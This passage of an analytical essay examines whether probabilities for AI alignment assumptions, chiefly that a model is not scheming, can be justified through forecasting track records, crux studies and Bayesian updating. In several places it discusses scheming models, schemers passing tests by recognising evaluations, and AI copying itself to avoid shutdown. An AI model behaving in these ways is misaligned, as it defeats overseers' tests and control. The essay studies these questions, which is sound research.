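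Let ε be G's lowest possible forecast, in this case 0.01. F and G differ only on events with true probabilities below ε, which make up a fraction ε of the total. On these events, F's expected logarithmic score is better by an amount roughly proportional to ε, so F's average advantage over all events is roughly proportional to ε². Luck makes the average of n scores vary by an amount proportional to 1/√n. F's advantage is therefore visible only if

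$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} < \varepsilon^2, \quad \text{which means} \quad n > \frac{1}{\varepsilon^4} = 100{,}000{,}000.$$

With the Brier score, the advantage is proportional to ε³, so n has to be about 1/ε⁶.

### Does the objection apply to N and I?

These numbers are so large partly because F and G predict different events, so one of them may get a luckier set. If they predicted the same events, most of the luck would cancel out, and a similar calculation gives about a hundred thousand forecasts for the logarithmic score. That is still far more than anyone could collect about events like human extinction.

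But most credences in alignment premises are not tiny. Carlsmith's reviewers, for example, gave most of his premises between 10% and 90%, and errors in that range can be detected from far fewer outcomes than errors in tiny probabilities. Suppose statements of some kind are true 75% of the time. After nine independent statements, a forecaster who gives each of them 75% has a 95% chance of outscoring one who gives each of them 25%. It takes about a hundred statements to have the same chance of outscoring a forecaster who gives each of them 60%.

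Errors about tiny probabilities also have little effect on a ranking, because scores use the probability of N, not the probability of scheming. If an assessor gave scheming a probability of 1% when the true probability was one in a million, the score of a method that needs N would be only 1% too low.

The thought experiment mostly doesn't apply here, but other parts of the objection do. Nobody can yet settle N for one highly capable model, let alone nine. Nine models from a few companies also wouldn't be independent tests, because similar training could make all of them schemers or none. Waiting for better evidence has a drawback too, since developers have to choose their methods before they know how the most capable models turn out.

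Choosing a reference class is as hard for N as it is for extinction. Someone could start from existing AI models, from employees who hide their aims until they get promoted, or from animals that behave differently when people are watching. People who disagree about N disagree about which of these a future model will resemble. A good record on election forecasts would not show that someone has chosen the right class.

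The objection is weaker for some versions of I. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones, such as scores on particular tests, because these events are neither unique nor rare and forecasters can build a track record on them. The version "By 2030, tools will detect deliberately planted deception in nine out of ten test models" is close to being a milestone, unlike "Interpretability scales to stronger models."

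Narayanan and Kapoor also limited their objection to public policy. They said that forecasts might help companies and other private decision makers, which would include a developer choosing between RLHF and debate, but not a regulator who wants to require one of them. Their book *AI Snake Oil*, published two months later, went further. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) quotes it as calling the whole idea of estimating the probability of AGI risk "not meaningful". The essay's arguments do not support this claim, because they show only that the estimates are hard to justify, and in the essay Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with Scott Alexander that unique events can have probabilities.

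### Replies

Alexander had defended probabilities for events that do not belong to a long series earlier in 2024, in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He argues partly that people already call things "unlikely" or "very unlikely", and that a percentage conveys the same thing with less confusion.

This works only if people would give roughly the same number when asked in a different way. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, describes a case where they didn't. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates to give the probability of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it gave them examples of very unlikely events and asked for a "1 in X" answer, the median was 1 in 15 million. Nobody would treat both as fair prices for the same bet, so it is doubtful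 that these people had a definite credence at all. But they were not AI experts, and wording would probably matter less for a statement like N, where most answers are far from zero.

Alexander also argues that a probability need not show how much someone knows. Heads has a probability of 50% both for a fair coin and for a coin biased in an unknown direction. He is right, but new evidence should affect the two probabilities differently. After ten heads in a row, the next toss of the fair coin is still 50% likely to be heads, while for the other coin the probability could easily be above 90%. Two alignment methods that both score 0.50 could differ in the same way, which would matter to anyone deciding what to study next. Alexander's answer is that people who care how much knowledge a number is based on can ask, but they may not realise that they need to. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks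 containment* (2026) observes that inside an AI lab, a 10% chance of catastrophe can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while most people would never accept such a risk from a plane or a drug.

He is less convincing when he says that someone with no knowledge about whether AI could destroy the world should give it 50%. With no knowledge, the probability depends on how we divide up the possibilities. N, the claim that a model is not scheming, gets 50% if we give equal probability to scheming and not scheming, but two-thirds if we give equal probability to aligned, misaligned without scheming, and scheming. His argument barely depends on this, because he thinks everyone does know something relevant, such as that most technologies have not destroyed the world.

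Alexander's best argument is about Samotsvety, a team of very successful forecasters. If they give a president's impeachment a 17% chance, that number is useful in ways that 38% is not. Events they give 17% happen about 17% of the time, and an oil trader who relied on their numbers would do better in the long run than one who guessed. Alexander sees no reason not to call such a number the probability. But we know Samotsvety's numbers are useful because many of their past questions have been resolved. Nobody has shown that credences in N are useful in this way, and Alexander accepts that probabilities about AI are "more lightly held" than those about politics.

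Molly Hickman, then a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in August 2024. Hickman pointed out that people who reject probabilities still make predictions. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and Hickman asked by how much. Numbers also make it easier to see what would change someone's mind. In Hickman's example, a sceptic puts the risk at one in a million and a worried person puts it at 10%. An AI-enabled cyberattack then shuts down the US power grid for a day. The sceptic, who had given such an attack a 1% chance, moves to one in a thousand, while the worried person, who had given it 80%, moves only to 10.2%.

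The sceptic's numbers are inconsistent. If there is a 1% chance of an attack that would raise the risk to one in a thousand, the risk before the attack must be at least one in 100,000, which is ten times the sceptic's original estimate. In a way, this helps Hickman's case, because nobody could have caught the mistake if the sceptic had only said "negligible". But if the sceptic had started at one in 50,000, the numbers would be consistent, and the example would give no reason to prefer them to the worried person's. Hickman later commented that single-number forecasts are not a very good way to set out people's models of the world.

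Narayanan and Kapoor repeated the argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, and added a distinction that bears on N. In early 2025, astronomers gave an asteroid called YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either on course to hit or not, and further measurements settled the matter. A 10% chance of nuclear war is different because it mostly reflects how unpredictable the future is. Narayanan and Kapoor group catastrophic misalignment with the asteroid as a "speculative" risk because research might show that the true risk is zero. N does resemble the asteroid's course once a model exists, but the astronomers based their 2% on measurements and a theory of orbits. The comparison is a good reason to research N, but it doesn't make today's credences in N more reliable.

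The AI Futures Project, whose members expect much faster AI progress, rejected the distinction in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). Forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On Metaculus, a quarter of them put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or lower, and a quarter put it at 40% or higher. In another dispute, two groups of skilled forecasters differed tenfold over the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that AI will erode social trust, although nobody has a precise model of that either. The AI Futures Project concludes that AI catastrophe is harder to forecast than nuclear war, but only by degree. This seems right, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already said that the lack of a reference class is a matter of degree. The difference can still be large, as the 250-fold gap between estimates of scheming suggests.

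The two sides later found that they agreed on more than their dispute over probabilities suggested. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor joined three forecasters of rapid AI progress in saying that alignment is unsolved and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They didn't need to give N a probability to say this. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor again asked for stronger justification for restrictions based on anticipated harms, and again offered no probabilities of their own.

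Alexander has since found that his own trust in forecasts has limits. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), he reported that the best AI forecasting systems were about as good as the best human forecasters. He asked two of them how likely the United States and China were to agree a treaty to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. His own movement was spending heavily on this goal. They gave 1% and 2.2%. Alexander decided that the question was probably outside the range of things they were good at, and admitted that he had rejected their forecasts "the first time they really challenge my worldview". He may be right about the range, but N would then be outside it too, because everyone could at least see whether a treaty had been agreed.

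## Is the disagreement about evidence, wording or worldview?

Alexander's view of the treaty didn't change after two forecasts contradicted it, so it must have rested on something else. To find out what a view rests on, people can look for its cruxes, the questions whose answers would change someone's mind about a larger disputed claim. If two researchers disagree about N only because they expect different results from some experiment, running it should resolve their disagreement. If no result would change either researcher's mind, they may mean different things by "scheming", or they may disagree because of their worldviews.

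### Measuring a crux

In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people who disagreed about AI catastrophe to look for cruxes together. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the full report by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes two measures for scoring the cruxes they found.

The value of information is how much learning the answer to a question would change one person's probability, on average. In one example, Alice gives a 20% chance to U, an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. The possible crux, C, is whether AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. Alice gives C a 35% chance. She would raise her probability of U to 28% if C happened and lower it to 15.7% if it didn't. For her credences to be coherent, these two figures must average 20% when weighted by their chances. Alice therefore can't expect to become more or less worried on average, but she can expect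 the answer to change her probability of U by an average of 0.35 × 8 + 0.65 × 4.3, or about 5.6 percentage points.

Rosenberg and colleagues use a logarithmic scale instead of percentage points, because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%:

$$\text{VOI} = P(C)\,D\big(P(U \mid C),\,P(U)\big) + P(\text{not } C)\,D\big(P(U \mid \text{not } C),\,P(U)\big)$$

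$$D(q, p) = q \log \frac{q}{p} + (1-q) \log \frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

Here D measures how far a probability moves from p to q. With base-10 logarithms, Alice's question scores 0.0045. The best possible question would reveal whether the catastrophe happens, and it would score 0.217 for someone who starts at 20%. Alice's question therefore scores about 2% of that maximum, which is roughly what the concerned participants' better cruxes achieved.

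The other measure, the value of discrimination, is how much the answer to a question would narrow the gap between two people's probabilities. Suppose Alice gives U 1% and Bob gives it 40%. Both would go to 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030. Without such growth, Alice would go to 0.1% and Bob to 0.7%. They disagree mainly about whether the growth will happen, since Alice gives it 1% and Bob 44%. Either answer would shrink their gap from 39 points to less than one, so the question is an almost perfect crux. A question has a negative score if its answer would probably widen the gap.

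### Eight weeks of argument

The study followed the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose critics suspected that the two sides had failed to persuade each other because they had barely engaged. This time the institute picked 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, who had all put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. The institute found them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and through a wider search. It expected each of them to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%.

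The participants worked throughout April and May 2023. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on a private forum and in about 35 moderated video calls, in which each person had to summarise the other's view before the pair looked for cruxes.

In *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Risk Analysis*, December 2025), the sceptics' median probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12% during the study, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this small change came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them credited the way governments and the public had begun to respond to AI after the release of GPT-4.

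Misunderstanding is a poor explanation for the result, because each group, when asked for the other side's best arguments, gave much the same list as the other side did. It is also not unusual for opponents to work together and keep their views. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in such projects, about 34% reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave more complicated answers.

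### How little the best cruxes would settle

Participants and staff proposed about 250 cruxes. The institute turned the most promising into 33 questions that participants spent about ten minutes on and four that they spent about an hour on. Nearly all of the questions were due to be answered by 2030.

The best question for narrowing the gap was whether METR (an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities) or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off "in the wild". Some version of this question was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. The table shows a pair in the middle of the range, under the aliases Rosenberg and colleagues gave them.

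| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that testers find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe by 2100, current estimate | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Catastrophe, if testers find them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Catastrophe, if testers do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Rosenberg and colleagues weighted the last two rows by combining the pair's chances of a positive finding into a single 22%. The expected gap is then 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, one point less than today. On their logarithmic scale, the disagreement shrinks by 5.35%.

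Even that one point depends on whose probabilities we use. With Yael's 31.5% chance of a positive finding, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, because Yael can't expect the finding to raise or lower Yael's estimate on average, and Blake's barely moves. With Blake's 15%, the expected gap falls to 20.9, because Blake expects the evidence to move Yael's estimate closer to Blake's. The two would get closer only if the testers found nothing, and then only because Yael would worry less.

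A positive finding would raise the sceptics' median tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave such a finding only a 1% chance. Arithmetic explains some of their apparent stubbornness, because someone whose estimate is 0.1% can coherently give at most a 10% chance that it will ever reach 1%.

Each group's most informative question resolving before 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the sceptics, it was whether the median superforecaster would put extinction from AI at 5% or more. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Nanda, would halve their estimates of catastrophe. Most sceptics who answered the question about the researchers said the answer would make no difference to them, so that question was also the most likely to widen the gap between the groups, by about 10% for the middle pair. A reasonable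 person can treat a trusted expert's change of mind as a sign of new evidence, but when the two groups trust different experts, the same news counts as evidence for only one of them.

Two of the questions came close to alignment assumptions. One asked whether, by 2030, there would be a theoretical solution to alignment that most people who had thought carefully about it accepted. Both groups gave this 5%. A yes would lower the concerned group's median from 25% to 2% and leave the sceptics' unchanged. The other asked whether there would be a language model that never describes violence, whatever the input, with theoretical reasoning to back this up. One participant thought this would take very advanced interpretability, so a yes would support I. It would lower the concerned group's median to 8% and again leave the sceptics' unchanged. The sceptics' low estimates rested on other things, such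 as how hard it would be to kill everyone. The study did not ask about N or I directly, so the sceptics might still take account of evidence about them if asked.

The institute chose people because they disagreed, so the gap between them doesn't measure how far experts in general differ. Leaving out everyone in the middle may also make the two camps look more separate than they are. Most of the sceptics were generalists and all the concerned participants were specialists, so a difference in worldview is hard to tell from a difference in training. With 11 people a side, few of the cruxes reliably outranked the others. Participants also judged each crux separately, so several answers together might close more than 5% of the gap. Better cruxes may exist, and *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested another way to find them, in which experts draw up linked sets of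 forecasting questions.

### How much of it is wording?

Some promising questions failed because of their wording. Both groups thought it mattered whether AIs with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as gaining resources and surviving (instrumental convergence). Yet a question about whether four peer-reviewed demonstrations of it would appear had no value for the median member of either group. One participant expected it to be easy to demonstrate. Another called the forecast "essentially meaningless" because everything depended on who judged what counted as a demonstration.

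Worldview can also affect how people read a question, a suggestion Rosenberg and colleagues credit to Alex Lawsen. Asked to imagine that an AI has resisted being shut down, a worried person may picture a system defying governments, while a sceptic may picture one that only technically meets the definition. One sceptic, James, said of the METR question that the abilities might exist in a "Yes, but only barely" form. Two people can therefore agree on a question's wording and still forecast different events, and more careful definitions will only partly fix this.

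The definition of catastrophe mattered even more. A catastrophe counted as existential only if it killed everyone or caused a collapse lasting at least a million years. The institute also asked about other outcomes, including a broader set in which AI causes extinction, halves the population or pushes average self-rated well-being below 4 out of 10. The table gives each group's median.

| Outcome | Concerned | Sceptics |
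|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 (final estimate) | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% |
| Broader set, before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Broader set, 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Broader set, 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Broader set, over the whole thousand years | 40% | 30% |

(The sceptics' three periods add up to about 40% rather than 30% because medians need not add.)

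The concerned group's probability of existential catastrophe before 2100 is about 170 times the sceptics'. For the broader set of outcomes, it is less than five times as high before 2100, and the two groups' probabilities are close over a thousand years. Much of the 170-fold ratio therefore comes from asking about an extreme outcome within one lifetime. In percentage points, though, the gap before 2100 is larger for the broader set (27 points) than for existential catastrophe (20 points). The closer agreement over a thousand years doesn't help much in choosing an alignment method, because a developer has to choose one for the next model, and the groups disagree about the near term.

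### Long arguments

Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the concerned group. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that still need people, slow progress in robotics and slow adoption.

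Rosenberg and colleagues connect these answers to views that go beyond AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived. The concerned group also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments. The sceptics doubted that such arguments help with forecasting and wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems.

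A sceptic can defend this distrust by pointing to how quickly a product of probabilities shrinks. Several sceptics argued that catastrophe needs many things to go wrong, but the concerned group argued that survival needs many things to go right. Both groups can multiply correctly and reach opposite conclusions, depending on which outcome they treat as the default. An assessor who lists what an alignment method needs in order to work has likewise chosen failure as the default.

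Economic growth is an example of how a default affects the reading of evidence. Ten participants thought growth above 15% in a single year by 2070 would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make catastrophe less likely, and four saw no effect. Some took such growth to mean that powerful AI can be controlled, and others took it to mean that dangerous AI was coming. Both camps had people on each side, so neither default determined how participants read the evidence.

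### Tools and agents

In his survey of AI experts, Field found two clusters of beliefs. In the "controllable tool" cluster, people who agreed that future AIs will have no goals of their own also tended to agree that we can always turn them off and that catastrophic risks are overstated. In the "uncontrollable agent" cluster, people who expected drives for self-preservation to emerge also tended to think that technical researchers should worry about catastrophe. People in the first cluster generally wanted AGI sooner.

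The evidence for two worldviews is weaker than the labels suggest. Field chose the statements in his network of beliefs because they had the strongest correlations, yet some of the links are as low as 0.25, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Some of the statements also nearly contradict each other. Anyone who thinks that AIs will have no drives should deny that drives for self-preservation will emerge, simply to be consistent, whatever their worldview.

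Field suspects that scepticism often comes from not knowing the research. Among people who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors) fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, so the worry could come before the knowledge. Field also gave each participant one of four short texts, chosen at random, and their beliefs hardly changed. The institute's sceptics are a better test of Field's explanation than a few minutes of reading, because they read a good deal of the case for concern and their views still changed little.

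One of Field's statements, that some AIs may deserve moral concern for their own welfare, fits neither cluster. Agreement with it had little correlation with the other answers. If a single attitude to AI were behind all the answers, it should have affected this one too. The clusters seem to be about the narrower subject of danger and control, though that subject includes both N and I.

### Where the arguments part

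Researchers can also look for people's cruxes by analysing their arguments instead of asking them for numbers. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) did this with guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, an interview series often about AI. It used language models to break each argument into premises and label them as facts, forecasts, definitions, causal claims or values. It then compared optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and looked for roots, meaning disagreements that would remain if the others were resolved.

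On existential risk, causal claims made up about 40% of the roots in the average pair, forecasts 26%, facts 19%, values 11% and definitions about 4%. Facts were a larger share of the premises, at 39%. The figure for definitions may understate the role of wording, because speakers left about 40% of their definitions unstated and the models had to infer them. CaML's respondents, who could explain themselves, often reported reading terms differently.

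An earlier version of *Why They Disagree*, a paper from the business school INSEAD, traced the dispute about existential risk to causal premises about whether AI is designed or emerges. Optimists tend to see AI as something people design, so its makers can anticipate its behavior and leave out dangerous drives. Pessimists see it as emerging from a process nobody fully controls, with abilities and failures that nobody planned. The revised version of September 2026 keeps this contrast, but it is partly the researchers' interpretation, because they matched up the two sides' arguments themselves. The material is also limited to what podcast guests chose to tell one host.

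Koçak and colleagues contrast their results with theories that explain disagreement by worldview and moral values. The results are evidence against a clash of values, but not against a clash of worldviews in the sense used here. A general belief about whether people can foresee what the complex systems they build will do is plausibly a worldview, and it would show up in the data as a causal premise.

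Disagreement about one premise can lead to several others. In one example, Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the risks are overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible, disagreed on seven points. Four of these followed from a fifth, whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. Someone who counted all seven as separate reasons to side with Yampolskiy would count that question five times.

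### What this means for N and I

The same double counting can happen with alignment assumptions. Suppose one assessor thinks developers can foresee what training will produce, and so gives N 0.9 and I 0.8. Another thinks training regularly produces things nobody intended, and so gives them 0.5 and 0.3. If both treat N and I as independent, representation engineering, which needs both assumptions, scores 0.72 with the first assessor and 0.15 with the second. A rival approach that needs neither, and that both assessors score at 0.50, ranks below representation engineering for the first assessor and above it for the second. Multiplying the second assessor's probabilities counts a single belief about training twice, as if it were two findings against representation engineering, one about models and one about tools.

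This differs from the problem of an assessor who multiplies credences that depend on each other. Each assessor here has multiplied correctly. The correlation is between people, in that anyone who knows an assessor's N can guess their I. (It matters again when someone combines several people's numbers.) A standard formula gives a rough idea of how much it matters. If k answers all have a correlation of r with each other, their average is only as reliable as the average of

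$$\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

independent answers. Five answers with a correlation of 0.25 are worth 2.5 independent ones, and five with a correlation of 0.8 are worth about 1.2.

The background belief that training produces things nobody intended may still be true, and if it is, the second assessor's low numbers may all be right. But the ranking is only as good as the evidence for that belief, and adding more assumptions that depend on it won't make the ranking better supported.

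Researchers could test whether one belief is responsible by asking the same people for their credences in N, I and a dozen other precisely worded assumptions. They could also ask for views on design and emergence, and on questions unrelated to AI, such as how quickly societies change. Correlated answers alone would not be enough, because people may have read the same experiments, and N and I are connected anyway, since good tools could help developers catch scheming. The evidence would be stronger if answers to the questions unrelated to AI predicted credences in N and I, or if the correlation between N and I disappeared among people who agree about design and emergence.

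How assessors change their minds would also be informative. After an interpretability result that bears only on I, an assessor's probability for N should change only as much as their own probability of N given I implies. If their probabilities for N, I and all the other assumptions jumped together, a general mood about AI would be the more likely cause.

Some people give mixed answers, which counts against a single belief behind all their estimates. Nanda is doubtful about interpretability, but he was also the most doubtful of Carlsmith's ten reviewers about the incentives to build dangerous systems. The superforecasters were pessimistic about alignment but optimistic about containing the damage. The three concerned participants who credited the political response to AI changed their estimates because of news about one part of the problem. Koçak and colleagues' data also count against a single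 belief, because pairs of arguments that clashed over existential risk had about 1.7 separate roots on average, and the pair from LeCun and Yampolskiy had three.

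## Can evidence or track records show whose probabilities are better?

If people base their probabilities for N and I on several separate beliefs, some people's beliefs may be better founded than others'. Their past forecasts could show whose are, once enough of the events they forecast have happened or failed to happen. New evidence could also help if it moved everyone towards the same answer.

### The tournament of 2022

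The Forecasting Research Institute designed the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament partly to build a track record. From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts on threats such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics made forecasts on 172 questions. Some questions could be scored by 2024 and others not until 2100, so accuracy on the early ones might eventually show whose forecasts to trust on the later ones.

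The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Few people changed their minds, even though the organisers offered money for persuading others, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Some participants blamed the format in the comments below the announcement. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies and struggling to read other people's hasty notes, and another thought written comments were unsuited to such complicated topics. But the institute's later study included video calls and weeks of discussion, and people changed their views hardly any more, so the format was probably not the main obstacle.

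The published version of the results, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues' *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025), calls the lack of movement in participants' forecasts puzzling if they were weighing evidence by the rules of probability. It is less puzzling, they write, if people look for evidence that confirms their views and worry less about accuracy when nobody will check the answer soon. This explanation fits the forecasts of the participants most worried about AI, which were extreme over the long range but not the short range. These participants also overestimated how worried other people were.

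The tournament also offers some evidence on whether worldviews influence these probabilities. People who gave higher probabilities of disaster from AI tended to give higher probabilities of disaster from engineered diseases and nuclear weapons too. A general sense of how fragile the world is would explain this pattern, but so would other things, such as a direct link between two of the risks, since AI might help someone make a pathogen. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, where all these risks are common topics, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

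Participants who best predicted other participants' forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe from every source. The institute is testing this skill as an early sign of reliability, because the long-range questions won't be answered for decades. Until some of them are, it is unclear whether people with this skill also forecast long-range events more accurately.

### What the settled questions showed

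By 2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance.

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened on three language model tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

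| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Experts' probability divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Multiplying the last column shows that the results would favour the experts by about 65 to 1 if each group were a single forecaster and the four outcomes were independent. The outcomes are far from independent, because anyone who underestimated how fast language models would improve was likely to be wrong about all four. If the four are counted as one surprise, they favour the experts by only about 3 to 1.

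On green technology, the experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters and less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, but the median expert had predicted $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes, while the experts had predicted 0.60 million and the superforecasters 0.32 million. The experts expected faster technological change than the superforecasters in both fields, but this made their forecasts more accurate in only one.

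The accurate forecasters did not agree with each other about long-term risk, so their accuracy does little to show whose alignment probabilities are better. The correlations between accuracy on the settled questions and estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero. Simple rules, such as predicting that nothing would change or that current trends would continue, did at least as well as individual forecasters. One reason is that many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, and such questions do little to separate good forecasters from bad ones.

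The 38 questions covered subjects such as bioweapons, energy and AI benchmarks, but not whether a model's good behaviour is sincere, so the results don't prove that forecasting skill is irrelevant to N. Someone could predict every benchmark score correctly and still misjudge N. Faster progress brings forward the date at which N matters, so a sceptic whose low estimate depended on slow progress should raise it, but one who thinks that even very capable models won't scheme has less reason to.

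Other track records seem to favor higher estimates of AI risk. A commenter on the tournament's announcement pointed out that Samotsvety and Metaculus had both done very well in Scott Alexander's forecasting contests, and that both put the risk from AI above the average superforecaster's estimate. The commenter admitted that the sample was tiny and that people in the same community influence each other.

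The next large set of answers is due in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AI with general human-level ability exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. The 2030 answers will be a better test of views on AI progress, but again not of views on N.

### When evidence brings people together

Another hope is that people with very different priors will converge as they see more evidence. In *Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information* (1962), the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that this happens under certain conditions. Two people hold probabilities P and Q, watch the same endless series of observations, and update on each one by the rules of probability. Suppose that P gives some positive probability to every event that Q does. Then, with probability 1 according to Q,

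$$\sup_A \big|\,P(A \mid x_1, \dots, x_n) - Q(A \mid x_1, \dots, x_n)\,\big| \to 0 \quad \text{as } n \to \infty$$

Here x₁ to xₙ are the observations so far, A can be any statement about later observations, and "sup" means the largest disagreement over all such statements. So the person who holds Q is certain that the largest disagreement will shrink to zero. If the condition also holds the other way round, both people are certain of this.

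The theorem's conditions are demanding. For example, someone who gives scheming a probability of exactly zero will never raise it, whatever the evidence. The theorem also sets no limit on how long agreement will take. Most importantly, it covers only what people will observe, so two people can come to agree on how a model will behave in every future test and still disagree about why.

Evidence can help, as in a case where an optimist gives a 5% probability that a model is scheming and a pessimist gives 80%. Their updates are easiest to follow in odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The optimist's odds are 1 to 19 and the pessimist's are 4 to 1, which is 76 times higher. To update, each multiplies their odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the model is scheming than if it is not.

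Suppose researchers find evidence of scheming, perhaps a hidden plan in the model's internal activity, and the optimist and the pessimist agree that its likelihood ratio is 19. The optimist's probability rises from 5% to 50%, and the pessimist's rises from 80% to about 99%. The gap between them shrinks from 75 percentage points to 49. A second independent piece of evidence of the same strength would take them to 95% and 99.9%.

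The pessimist's odds are still 76 times the optimist's, because multiplying both by the same number cannot change their ratio. But the two people may now agree on what to do. In the earlier comparison, RLHF's other assumptions had a probability of 0.6 given N, and a rival that did not need N scored 0.50. At first, the optimist gives RLHF 0.57 and the pessimist gives it 0.12, so the optimist prefers RLHF and the pessimist prefers the rival. After the first piece of evidence, the optimist's score for RLHF falls to 0.30, and both prefer the rival.

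Equally strong evidence against scheming would lower the pessimist's credence in scheming to 17%. RLHF would then score 0.496, just below the rival, so this evidence would not quite have the same effect.

### One clean test, two readings

People who disagree about scheming often also disagree about what the evidence means. Suppose the model passes a test designed to catch schemers. Both assessors think a non-scheming model would certainly pass. The optimist thinks a schemer would pass only 30% of the time, since it would usually slip up. The pessimist thinks it would pass 90% of the time, since it would usually recognise the test.

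| | Optimist's credence in scheming | Pessimist's credence in scheming | Ratio of their odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | 5% | 80% | 76 |
| After evidence with an agreed likelihood ratio of 19 | 50% | 98.7% | 76 |
| Instead, after a clean test they read differently | 1.6% | 78% | 228 |

The clean test multiplies the optimist's odds by 0.3 and the pessimist's by 0.9. Both become less worried, but the ratio of their odds triples. They still rank RLHF and its rival in opposite orders, though neither has made an arithmetic mistake. This makes the lack of movement in the tournament less puzzling than Karger and colleagues suggest, because people who follow the rules of probability can share evidence for months and still disagree widely.

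The result also doesn't show which of them was the better forecaster. Before the test, the optimist should have given a clean result a 96.5% chance and the pessimist 92%, so an onlooker who judged them by their predictions would favour the optimist by only 1.05 to 1.

Whether more tests would help depends on what the pessimist's 90% means. If a schemer has an independent 90% chance of passing each test, 42 clean tests in a row would bring the pessimist's credence in scheming below 5%. But the 90% might instead be the chance that a schemer can recognise every test of this kind. The first clean test would then rule out the schemers that can't, and later ones would add nothing. If the optimist's 30% means the same sort of thing, both will expect every later test to be clean, which is the agreement that Blackwell and Dubins's theorem guarantees. But the optimist's credence in scheming will stay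 at 1.6% and the pessimist's at 78%.

### Evaluation awareness

Whether a schemer would pass a test depends heavily on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs in one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings.

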